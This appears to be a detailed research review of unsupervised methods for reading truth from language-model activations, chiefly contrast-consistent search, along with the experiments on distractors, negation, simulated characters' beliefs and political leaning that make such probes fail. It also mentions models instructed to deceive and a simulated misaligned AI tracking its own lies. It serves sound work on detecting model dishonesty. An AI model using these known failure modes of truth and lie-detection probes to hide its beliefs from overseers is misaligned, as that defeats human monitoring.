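The default prompt had no instructions. The "literal" prompt told the model to take each question literally and as a question about the real world, to research each answer carefully, to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith. The instructions came from the TruthfulQA paper, which reported that they improved models' written answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied them word for word to test a prompt that people might ordinarily use.

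On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and Professor Smith prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. Since the literal prompt helped too, the improvement did not depend on mentioning a professor. T5-11B, however, stayed mostly at chance with every prompt, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no systematic difference between prompts, apart from a clear gain for k-means with the Professor Smith prompt.

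Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the methods respond to irrelevant wording, because a method that detected knowledge should not need an instruction to read questions literally. But the instruction may be relevant. If someone asks how many lives a cat has, "nine" is the right answer in folklore but not in biology. A model that predicts text has to infer which context applies, and the literal prompt makes that clear. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, July 2023) had already suggested a similar change of wording, asking the model to "think hard" about a sentence in the hope that its representation of truth would become easier to find.

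This explanation fits the Chinchilla result at least as well as the critics' own, since the instructions that helped were ones that rule out myths. But it is little help to someone who wants to use CCS, because without labels they could not have discovered that the default prompt was the bad one.

The experiment also doesn't show what the probes found instead of truth. Popular belief, the obvious candidate, explains the scores poorly. Where the false answers are popular misconceptions, a probe that followed popular belief would be wrong nearly every time, and truth-disambiguation would reverse its answers and score it as nearly perfect. So poor accuracy suggests that the probes followed something else, or nothing in particular. For the same reason, good accuracy with the literal prompt doesn't prove that those probes found truth. Adding questions on which popular belief is correct would have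 distinguished probes that follow truth from probes that follow popular belief.

### Sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a case where CCS clearly missed the truth without any planted word. They started with the supervised probes of Azaria and Mitchell (2023), which were small neural networks trained to recognise true statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA-30b, and the probes did well on topics left out of training. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

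| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations in training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Most of these probes scored lower than that until their training included negations. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, and most of the real probes scored between that and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

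*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises a later finding that allows a milder conclusion. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation, and adding negated statements to the training data separates them. On this account, the model does represent truth, but the training data were too narrow to isolate it. Levinstein and Herrmann did include negations, but for the test on facts they added only 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, which may have been too few. Narrow training data is also a wider problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) lists several studies in which truth probes failed to carry over to other datasets, and a few in which they partly succeeded.

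For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann used each sentence and its negation as a contrast pair. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

| Layer (of 60) | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

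In layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave almost every affirmative sentence a value near 1 and almost every negated one a value near 0, although only about half of each were true. In layer 52, they reached a low loss in some other way that Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify.

The normalisation step should have prevented this, because it subtracts constant differences such as the presence of "not". Huben's *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022) had described one way it could fail. Suppose a feature is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones, but has the wrong sign in a share r of cases. The affirmative average is then 1 − 2r. After subtraction, the ordinary affirmative sentences are at 2r and the exceptions at 2r − 2, while the negated sentences have the same values with opposite signs. With r = 3%, 97% of affirmative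 sentences are at +0.06 and the rest at −1.94. Both groups now average zero, but the sign still identifies a sentence's group 97% of the time, and a probe with large enough weights can use it.

Whether this happened in LLaMA-30b is unknown. The probes in the table also had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could use any difference between the two groups that remained after subtracting an average. Levinstein and Herrmann reported similar outcomes from the other variants they tried. CCS does not always fail on plain statements, however, since Schouten and Bloem later got 98% accuracy with it on statements about cities and countries. Levinstein and Herrmann's result is good evidence that a low loss can accompany near-chance accuracy on unaltered sentences, but weaker evidence about rival beliefs, because the feature the probes found was a by-product of how the pairs were built.

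### Which rivals consistency can exclude

Levinstein and Herrmann expected better normalisation to remove the negation problem, but they thought the approach would still fail because consistency does not distinguish truth from similar properties, such as being "true and commonly believed". For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one.

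The identity is correct, but it does not quite describe what CCS tests, because the other half of a contrast pair is the negated sentence, which may be both true and commonly believed, or neither. The table compares this example with their simpler one, "believed by most people", assuming that the probe detects the same property in both halves and that most people hold some view on the matter.

| The sentence is | "Believed by most people": p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | "True and commonly believed": p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
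|---|---|---|
| true and widely believed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| true but widely denied | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| false but widely believed | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| false and widely denied | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The compound property breaks the consistency condition in the two middle rows, where truth and popular opinion differ, so CCS would penalise it if the data contained such cases. Popular belief on its own satisfies the condition in every row. The condition can therefore exclude some mixtures of truth with something else, but not a complete set of beliefs held by someone else.

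### Beliefs that belong to other people

Language models train on text written by people who disagree with one another. The critics therefore expect models to represent many people's beliefs as well as the truth, and any of these could satisfy the CCS loss.

Stricter consistency tests may not help much. Filan suggested to Varma that a probe could also be required to respect implication, so that if it labels both A and "A implies B" as true, it must label B as true. Varma replied that such tests still couldn't distinguish the model's own beliefs from those of simulated people whose beliefs also pass, and that he grew more pessimistic as models became more powerful. They also discussed the extreme case of a model that imagines the world in which it is wrong about some claim, as careful reasoners sometimes do. It would then represent a coherent set of beliefs that matched its own almost everywhere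 but gave the opposite answer on that claim.

Huben had made an early version of the argument within weeks of the original CCS paper. Burns expected an advanced model to contain about three truth-like features: what a human would say, what a well-intentioned superhuman system would say, and what a badly intentioned one would say. Huben thought that a model good at role-play could have hundreds, since each political outlook might come with its own superhuman version, and that the majority of them need not be right. But he allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a "stronger signal" than the rest, and wanted this tested experimentally. The strength of the signal matters because CCS depends much more on which feature stands out than on how many there are.

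The forum reader's objection that a base model has no belief of its own, because it only imitates human writers, would weaken the case for seeking such a signal. Philosophers have disagreed over a similar point. Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and so does not make judgements. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a system's aim doesn't determine how it pursues that aim. An investor may care only about profit, but her beliefs about firms help her make it. Beliefs may likewise help a model predict text, so whether language models track truth is an empirical question. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) offered some evidence from controlled experiments, arguing that a truth direction can arise simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

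A more direct test needs a text in which someone's beliefs differ from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories like this. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two sets of supervised linear probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the sentence was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

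Probes could predict the true state of affairs from the activations of many attention heads. For most heads, they predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but for a small group in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found also changed the model's answers. One such change raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, while a change along a random direction made no difference.

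These results support both sides. The critics were right that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts, in a form that a linear probe can read. But the facts could be read from far more heads, as Huben had thought possible. The number of heads is only a rough guide to salience, because supervised probes can also read weak features. The stories also draw attention to the character's belief, much as the Alice prompts do.

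Models may not compute such beliefs when the text doesn't require them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traced how a model answers questions about two characters who may not see each other's actions. The model ties each character to an object and its state, and retrieves the relevant state when asked about it. If that is typical, a model reading a plain statement that mentions no character may not represent any character's belief, so CCS would have none to find. Burns had predicted something close to this about Bill Gates.

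This might explain why the critics' own search for politically mistaken beliefs failed. Most of them were still at least 90% confident in their hypothesis afterwards. Someone who thought the failure was twice as likely if the hypothesis was false would have had to start at 97% confidence to end up at 94%. Their confidence therefore came mainly from the argument about simulated characters, and the experiment did little to test it. Political leaning was first properly tested in 2026, on a dataset of real politicians' statements.

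### Truth directions that move with the context

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) examined how the surrounding text affects probes that do find truth. They put a premise before each statement they tested. A premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more probable, while an unrelated sentence or random characters should not change its probability.

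For probes trained on statements without premises, irrelevant text often moved the output about as far as the real premise did. When the training data included premises, irrelevant text had 0.4 to 0.8 times the effect of the real premise on Llama-2-7b. This shows that meaningless wording influences truth probes, as Farquhar and colleagues had inferred from TruthfulQA. It does not establish that such wording displaces truth, since the supervised probes were still 86% to 96% accurate on science questions when a relevant premise was present.

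Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version depended more on whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect, and less on the model's own assessment. Instruction tuning may make models less sensitive to stray words, as Varma expected, but also more likely to represent as true whatever the prompt asserts.

Larger shifts occur when the model itself has taken a position in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes on yes-or-no questions with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe's direction flipped, and false answers now looked factual. This supports the view that an instruction can change what a model represents,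 not just confuse the probe.

Lampinen and colleagues next included opposite-day prompts in the training data, to find a direction that would still work under the reversal. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The probe mostly still worked on general science questions but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but stayed at 95% on general facts. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

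They also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on general questions without a conversation. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance even on general questions, where the supervised probes had largely held up. Nobody had planted a distractor to produce this failure. But CCS was trained in one context and tested in another, so the experiment shows that the probes did not transfer. It doesn't show what CCS would have found if trained on the conversations, or identify a rival feature.

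Not every role has such an effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. They used supervised truth probes to score claims that the character would have accepted but are now known to be false, such as that an ether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the character moved the scores of these claims by only 0.05. A prompt alone also changed them little, although the model identified itself as the character every time. A more thorough form of character training moved them by 0.12.

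This counts against a strong version of the critics' worry, that playing a character replaces the model's representation of truth with the character's beliefs. A weaker version still stands, because false claims that the character would accept looked less false than other false claims on the same topics. Supervised probes are also trained to find truth, so they would miss a character's belief stored along another direction, which an unsupervised method might find.

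The difference from Gemma may come from the test situation. Lampinen and colleagues tested answers after the model had apparently argued for a position over several turns, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested separate statements under a fixed role. Results also depend on which token's activations are read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that, for characters who contradict the facts, a standard truth probe was close to chance at the last token of their statement but did much better at the token that ends the speaker's turn.

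Varma had hoped that a model might work out what is true in its earlier layers and what some agent believes only in later ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar pattern in a model instructed to deceive. Probes trained on cases where the model answered truthfully still read the true answer in the middle layers, and their readings reversed only in later layers. If this held generally, the last layer, which Burns and colleagues used by default, would be a poor place to look for truth. But in Gemma, the reversal on conversation topics was already present in the first layers where factuality could be read, about a third of the way through the model.

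## The 2026 tests on more realistic data

In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested whether other features displace truth on data closer to real use, and whether methods other than CCS share this weakness. One of the features they tested was political leaning, which the critics had tried unsuccessfully to use as a natural distractor in 2023. Fabien Roger, who worked on the 2026 tests, had earlier re-run the original CCS experiments.

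Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had just found that ordinary benchmarks are too easy to answer such questions. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), they reported that a simple method without labels closed 83–100% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. But they called their test conditions idealised, because the training sets were roughly balanced and no prevalent feature was more salient than the right answer.

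### The methods and the rules

The tests of salient features used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant. During training, no method could use labels for the task itself or information about which rival features the data contained, but some could use labels for a much easier task.

| Method | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answer words |
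| Random few-shot prompt | Does the same after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Does the same after examples with the model's own earlier labels |
| Random probe | Reads the activations along a random direction |
| CCS and PCA | Search the unlabelled contrast pairs for a direction |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |

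Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles of probes and training on a mix of labelled and unlabelled data as possible remedies. They used supervised probes and prompts with correct labels as upper bounds for comparison.

Bootstrapping works in rounds. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, the model first labels some examples without help. Those labeled examples go into prompts with eight examples each, and the model's answers to those prompts become the labels in prompts with 128 examples. Accuracy can rise from round to round, but a consistent error could also grow, because a model that starts by sorting on the wrong feature then sees examples labeled by that feature.

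Canavan and colleagues took "true" to be whichever end of an unsupervised probe's direction gave the higher AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random true example scores above a random false one. Like truth-disambiguation, this method uses the correct labels, and it gives unsupervised probes a small advantage. An unsupervised probe with an AUROC of 0.4 is recorded at 0.6, whereas a zero-shot prompt or an easy-to-hard probe would keep the 0.4. Because the higher score is always recorded, a wrong choice of sign can't explain the failures of CCS and PCA.

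### A professor's answer, odd punctuation and a change of tense

GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems. For each problem, the prompt contained two solutions written by language models, one correct and one incorrect, and a claim that the first was more correct than the second. The methods had to label this claim true or false. Canavan and colleagues then made three altered versions of the data, in each of which they favoured or changed one solution chosen at random.

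| Added feature | What the experimenters did | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Added a line in which a professor gives the same answer as the chosen solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Gave the chosen solution extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Rewrote the chosen solution in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

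A method that always followed the professor would still be right half the time, so a ten-point fall in accuracy can mean that a method follows the professor on a large share of the problems. If a method normally gets a share a of the answers right and begins to follow the professor on a share f of the problems, its accuracy falls by about f(a − 0.5). For a method that was 70% accurate, a ten-point fall means following the professor on half the problems.

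The professor is a milder distractor than the original Alice, whom everyone copied, because the prompt mentions the professor's answer only once and doesn't say that anyone agrees with it. But a professor's opinion about a maths problem is also evidence, and Llama 3.1 8B was not good at judging solutions without help. When Shrivastava and colleagues had the same model judge GSM8K solutions in a slightly different format, it reached only about 68% accuracy, even with sixteen correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Someone who is right 68% of the time, and who thinks professors are right 90% of the time, should defer to the professor whenever the two disagree. In this dataset, deferring would score 50%, because the experimenters had made the professor's answers random.

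Part of the fall may therefore come from giving reasonable weight to a source that seemed reliable, so this result is weak evidence that irrelevant features displace truth. The fall is still a problem for a user who wants to check the professor's answer.

Punctuation and tense really are irrelevant, and they did little harm. They are the closest equivalents here to the random words "Banana" and "Shed", but this test was fairer because the activations came from the answer word instead of the distractor itself. The result supports the defenders' suspicion that the random words exaggerated the danger from meaningless quirks. It also fits Varma's expectation that opinions would be the more lasting problem, although with the professor's line, as with Alice's, it is unclear whether a probe tracks an opinion or a repeated answer.

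### Features that were already in the text

To test a competing feature that nobody had to insert, Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a dataset that Wang introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017). It contains about 12,800 short statements rated for truthfulness by editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues used two uncorrelated labels for each statement, one for its accuracy and one for its political leaning. One prompt claimed that the statement was politically left-wing, and the other that it was factually correct.

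They ran a similar test on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites with crowdsourced ratings. Each prompt contained a claim that a comment was either toxic or sexually explicit.

| Dataset | The prompt asks about | Most methods' answers best match | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Leaning | Leaning | None |
| LIAR | Accuracy | Leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Toxicity | None reported |
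| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, or both about equally | Bootstrapped few-shot prompt |

The LIAR result is the more important of the two. The statements came from real public debate, no character offered an opinion, and the prompt specified what the user wanted to know, yet most methods still sorted the statements by politics. The ensembles that avoided the distractor on LIAR failed on Civil Comments, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse, so no method succeeded on both datasets.

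One reservation about LIAR is that its accuracy prompt introduces the text as a "Political Statement" and then refers to it as "the given political statement". This wording is a much weaker cue than the Alice prompt, but a version without the word "political" would have been an easy control.

More seriously, an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used PolitiFact claims to study whether a poster's job affects a model's verdict. They excluded claims from the middle of the rating scale and gave the model four worked examples. Even so, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B separated false claims from true ones by only 0.85 on their probit scale, roughly the difference between answering "False" with 66% probability and with 34%. A model about a ninth the size probably knows less, whereas a statement's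 leaning is often obvious from its vocabulary.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The PCA ensembles matched accuracy better than they matched leaning, so the activations did contain information about accuracy that other methods missed. The probes also used a layer that Canavan and colleagues had selected because CCS did best there on unmodified maths problems. Another layer might suit political facts better.

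Civil Comments is weaker evidence because its two features, toxicity and sexual explicitness, overlap. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), the raters recorded sexual explicitness as a subtype of toxicity. A method that looks for toxicity will therefore be right about many sexually explicit comments, and some methods matched the two labels about equally well. The result still counts against the view that a clear prompt is enough to select the right feature.

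### What remains of the charge

LIAR shows that real data can contain features like the planted ones, contrary to the general objection that they contain nothing similar. Its statements split into two large groups by political leaning. No experimenter added this split, and contrast-consistent search found it instead of the feature specified in the prompt.

The narrower objection, that such cases are rare, remains unanswered. Canavan and colleagues chose sycophancy, political bias and toxicity because these were already known to cause trouble for language models, so their results can't show how common strong rival features are. Their summary also calls punctuation and tense "toy" features, but their main example of an unrealistic dataset is the mixture of maths and politics described below, not LIAR.

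In the study's other tests, competing features appeared that nobody had intended. On sequences of computer commands, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when 99% or all of the training examples were safe. Results were weak even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to features such as answer length. When maths problems were mixed with political opinions that have no right answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and bootstrapped prompting came to treat every liberal opinion as correct.

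These experiments also show more concretely how CCS could fail without the user noticing. A user might tune CCS on ordinary maths problems, get good results, and then apply it to political claims. The probe would sort the claims into two groups as before, and without PolitiFact's ratings the user could not tell that the groups were left and right. Canavan and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate new methods on data with the difficulties expected in use. They add that a method might pass all of their own benchmarks and still fail on a difficulty that nobody foresaw.

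### A weakness beyond CCS

Prompts and easy-to-hard probes also failed, so the dispute is no longer only about CCS. The critics' theorems concern the CCS loss, but a zero-shot prompt has no loss to minimise, and an easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels. A user who abandoned CCS for one of these methods after reading the 2023 critique would still have picked up political leaning on LIAR.

It is less clear that salience explains all of these failures, although Canavan and colleagues suggest it does. CCS and PCA search the LIAR statements for a prominent direction, so they may well find political leaning. But the easy-to-hard probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the prominence of political leaning in the LIAR statements can't have affected its training.

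One possibility is that the directions for leaning and truth overlap. Suppose the probe points exactly along the truth direction, which has a cosine of 0.24 with the leaning direction. Leaning then adds 0.24 times its own strength to the probe's score, so it outweighs truth once it is a little over four times as strong. If the cosine were 0.01, leaning would have to be a hundred times as strong. These figures come from a related case in the deep layers of the base model OLMo-2 32B, where AlDahoul and Zaki found a cosine of −0.24 between the direction for a poster's lower-status job and the direction for "false", compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

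Another possibility is that the model itself treats left-wing statements as more likely to be true, or the reverse. Bootstrapped prompting's preference for liberal opinions is some evidence for this. If so, a probe that follows political leaning may correctly reflect the model's judgement, and better elicitation would not fix the fault in that judgement. The success of the PCA ensembles suggests that the model also holds more accurate information, but it doesn't establish whether that information or the politically skewed judgement should count as the model's belief.

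An intervention could help distinguish these explanations. AlDahoul and Zaki added the job direction to the activations and measured how much the model's true-or-false answer changed. In the base model, pushing the activations towards a lower-status job made "true" slightly more likely, by about as much as changing the job in the text did. Canavan and colleagues did not run the same test with political leaning, which would show whether the model uses leaning to judge accuracy or merely represents it nearby.

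### Measuring salience before the contest

The salience explanation is circular. Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is more salient than accuracy because most methods found it, then suggest that the methods found it because it is more salient. They also rank the salience of the professor, punctuation and tense by how much damage each did. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, but it would have fitted whichever feature the methods had found.

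In their test with poems about the sun, Wen and colleagues avoided the problem because the model could not have known the user's preference. This works only in extreme cases. Predicting whether leaning or accuracy will win requires a measurement.

A supervised probe can read a feature accurately even if the feature is not prominent or does not affect the model's answers, so the probe's accuracy is not a suitable measure of prominence. AlDahoul and Zaki's probes could read both a poster's job and their star sign almost perfectly, yet pushing the activations along the star-sign direction affected the answers no more than a random push did.

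A better candidate is the share of the variation in the activations that a feature explains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured it by predicting the activations φ from the value of the feature f with a linear regression W. With the average activation subtracted, the share is roughly

R² = 1 − E‖φ − Wf‖² / E‖φ‖²

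where E is the average over texts. For CCS and PCA, one would apply this to the normalised pair differences. If leaning contributed a variance of 16 to those differences and accuracy a variance of 4, with nothing else present, their shares would be 80% and 20%, and PCA should find leaning. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, which is what the present explanation lacks.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also give a reason to expect truth to be less prominent than easier features on hard questions. They trained small networks to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance and alone determined the two main clusters in the activations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. If language models behave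 similarly, political leaning would tend to be more prominent than accuracy even in a model that had learned both equally well. But such biases shrank or reversed in some settings, so researchers would still need to measure how prominent each feature is in a given language model.

Overlapping features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness need a further step. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a regression that reconstructs the activations from several features together, then leaves out one feature at a time. The increase in error shows what each feature contributes beyond the others. Experimenters could also vary a feature's strength separately from its agreement with the truth, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) did for image classifiers. In the maths test, they would change how prominently the professor's answer appears without changing how often the professor is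 right.

An independent measure would be most useful in the argument about how often a rival feature is stronger than truth. Researchers could compare the strength of truth with that of each known rival across a large sample of ordinary labelled datasets.

Such a survey would miss rival features that nobody had thought to label. Labels aren't needed for the ranking of directions that Schouten and Bloem used to explain CCS's unreliable seeds. On COPA, the test of cause and effect, two directions stood out instead of one. Schouten and Bloem read the examples that scored highest and lowest on the stronger direction, and found unpleasant outcomes at one end ("His guests went hungry") and pleasant ones at the other ("His guests were gracious"). Using the weaker direction to pick answers gave 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

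COPA was one of the ten datasets in the 2022 study, so the original benchmarks already contained a plausible, naturally occurring competitor to truth. Schouten and Bloem identified this feature as sentiment by inspection, without testing it against sentiment labels, and they used Llama-2-7b, which is newer than the 2022 models. A user can tell from their ranking that two features are competing, but they needed the correct answers to establish that truth was the weaker one.

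## Whether the problem can be repaired without labels

A repair without labels must either remove the rival feature before the search or recognise truth among the candidates afterwards.

### Listing the candidates

In December 2022, Burns proposed running CCS repeatedly to find several candidate probes, then identifying the one that represented truth. After finding one probe with a low loss, the user would look for another whose answers did not correlate with the first probe's, and so on. He expected a short list from which the user could choose with one to three yes-or-no decisions. He thought that needing even ten decisions, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

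To identify the model's own beliefs without labels, Burns wanted to use questions on which people have no view. A probe for what a human would say should give answers near 0.5 on these questions, while a probe for the model's beliefs should be confident. CCS might even find the second probe by itself if trained only on such questions, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for both halves of every pair has a loss of 0.25. One reader objected that people can be confident and wrong, like those watching the vault's doctored camera. Burns answered that the experimenter can pick questions where people know that they don't know the answer.

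That answer works if human belief is the only alternative, but it does not exclude a simulated expert, who would be as confident as the model itself. Burns also considered a model that simulates a misaligned AI system. He suggested that such a system would have to keep track of its own lies, so its representations should predict those lies better than an honest system's would. He described these proposals as a rough sketch.

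Another reader argued that the list could be extremely long. Suppose a model gives each fact its own dimension, so that three true statements have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their negations have the same activations with the signs flipped. The direction (1, 1, 1) then labels all three statements true, and (1, −1, 1) labels the second one false. Both are perfectly consistent under negation, as are the other six combinations of signs. With d facts, there are 2ᵈ such directions.

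A third participant replied that a model cannot compute more features than its number of parameters allows. But CCS searches for directions, and a direction can have a low loss even if the model never computes it as a feature. The reader who gave the example thought this exact encoding unlikely, and expected models to store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Twenty independent groups would still allow about a million combinations. One label from each group would be enough to choose among them, but people could not supply one for a group whose facts they cannot judge.

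The same reader suggested a way to avoid choosing. To check a doubtful plan, the user would search for a consistent, salient probe that separates it from obviously good plans, and reject the plan if such a probe exists. This should catch any plan that the model considers bad, though with some false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the number of candidate probes. In the example with one dimension per fact, each statement has a consistent direction that separates it from all the others, so the test would reject everything. Requiring the probe to be salient might prevent this, but then the method would depend on salience again.

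The critics doubted that anyone could pick out the model's knowledge even from a short list of plausible candidates. They also thought that some features might appear only under a particular prompt, in which case the model's knowledge might not be on the list. They found it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others, but they had tried and failed to find a way to search for this difference. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that research into the internal mechanisms of models might reveal such a way.

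### Normalising each group separately

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractor feature before running CCS or PCA. They averaged the two activations of each contrast pair and clustered the averages. Within each cluster, they normalised the activations from the two halves of the pairs separately, as CCS normally does across the whole dataset. They then trained CCS or PCA as usual. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

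The four-direction model used earlier for "Banana" and "Shed" shows why this can work. There, t stands for the answer word, d for the planted word and s for the sentiment of the review:

φ = a·t·u₁ + b·d·u₂ + c·t·d·u₃ + e·t·s·u₄

Because t is +1 in one half of a pair and −1 in the other, every term that contains t cancels in the average, leaving only b·d·u₂. The clusters therefore separate "Banana" from "Shed" regardless of truth. Within the "Banana" cluster, d is always +1, so the average of the x⁺ texts is a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c·u₃. Subtracting this average leaves e·s·u₄, the truth term. It also removes the term for the combination of planted word and answer word, which ordinary normalisation would have kept.

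The strength b now matters a great deal, although it made no difference to ordinary CCS. If the model represents the planted word weakly by itself but strongly in combination with the answer, the clustering may miss it.

A more serious problem arises if the model also represents the review's sentiment by itself, as a term f·s·u₅, because that term remains in the pair average too. If f is large enough for the clustering to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones, every x⁺ text in a favourable cluster is true, and the subtraction also removes truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the pair averages containing no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

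The method did help on the planted features. The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B in per cent.

| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, default prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

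Clustering recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed PCA. Clustering made no difference in the last three rows, which test instructions like those the critics had used on TruthfulQA. The texts in those rows come from CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions. When every text has the same instruction, the algorithm has no groups to separate, so it cannot correct for an instruction that changes whose knowledge the model represents. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method addresses distracting features but cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

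When Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on maths problems with a professor's answer, neither CCS nor PCA improved appreciably. They do not explain the failure. The "Banana" reviews all share a word, but the problems on which the professor agrees with the first solution share only a relation between two numbers that change every time, which may not form a visible cluster. Political leaning on LIAR would have been a more promising test, since statements on the same side often share vocabulary, but Canavan and colleagues did not run the method there.

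### Many probes and a few easy answers

If truth is a prominent direction but not the most prominent one, combining many directions may recover it. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA components, and weighted the probes in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but it does not favor truth over a rival feature. Averaging 100 scores with independent errors reduces the error tenfold but does not reduce any political slant the scores share.

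The other scheme weights each probe by how well it does on labelled comparisons of two numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on a mixture of the CCS loss on the task itself and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. They hoped that CCS would find the concepts that matter in the task data and that the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones.

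The success of the PCA ensembles on LIAR makes sense if truth often lies in a later component, as Schouten and Bloem had found on three other datasets. The mixed loss failed on both LIAR and Civil Comments. Its failure on LIAR isn't surprising, because labels can exclude a rival feature only if that feature varies in the labelled data, and the easy labelled statements are about numbers, which have no political leaning. A probe can therefore add weight along the leaning direction without making any more mistakes on those statements.

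On the maths problems with a professor's answer, Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes so that each had equal influence on the ensemble, and the results got worse. One might have expected an improvement, since PCA components differ greatly in variance.

### Labels that predict one another

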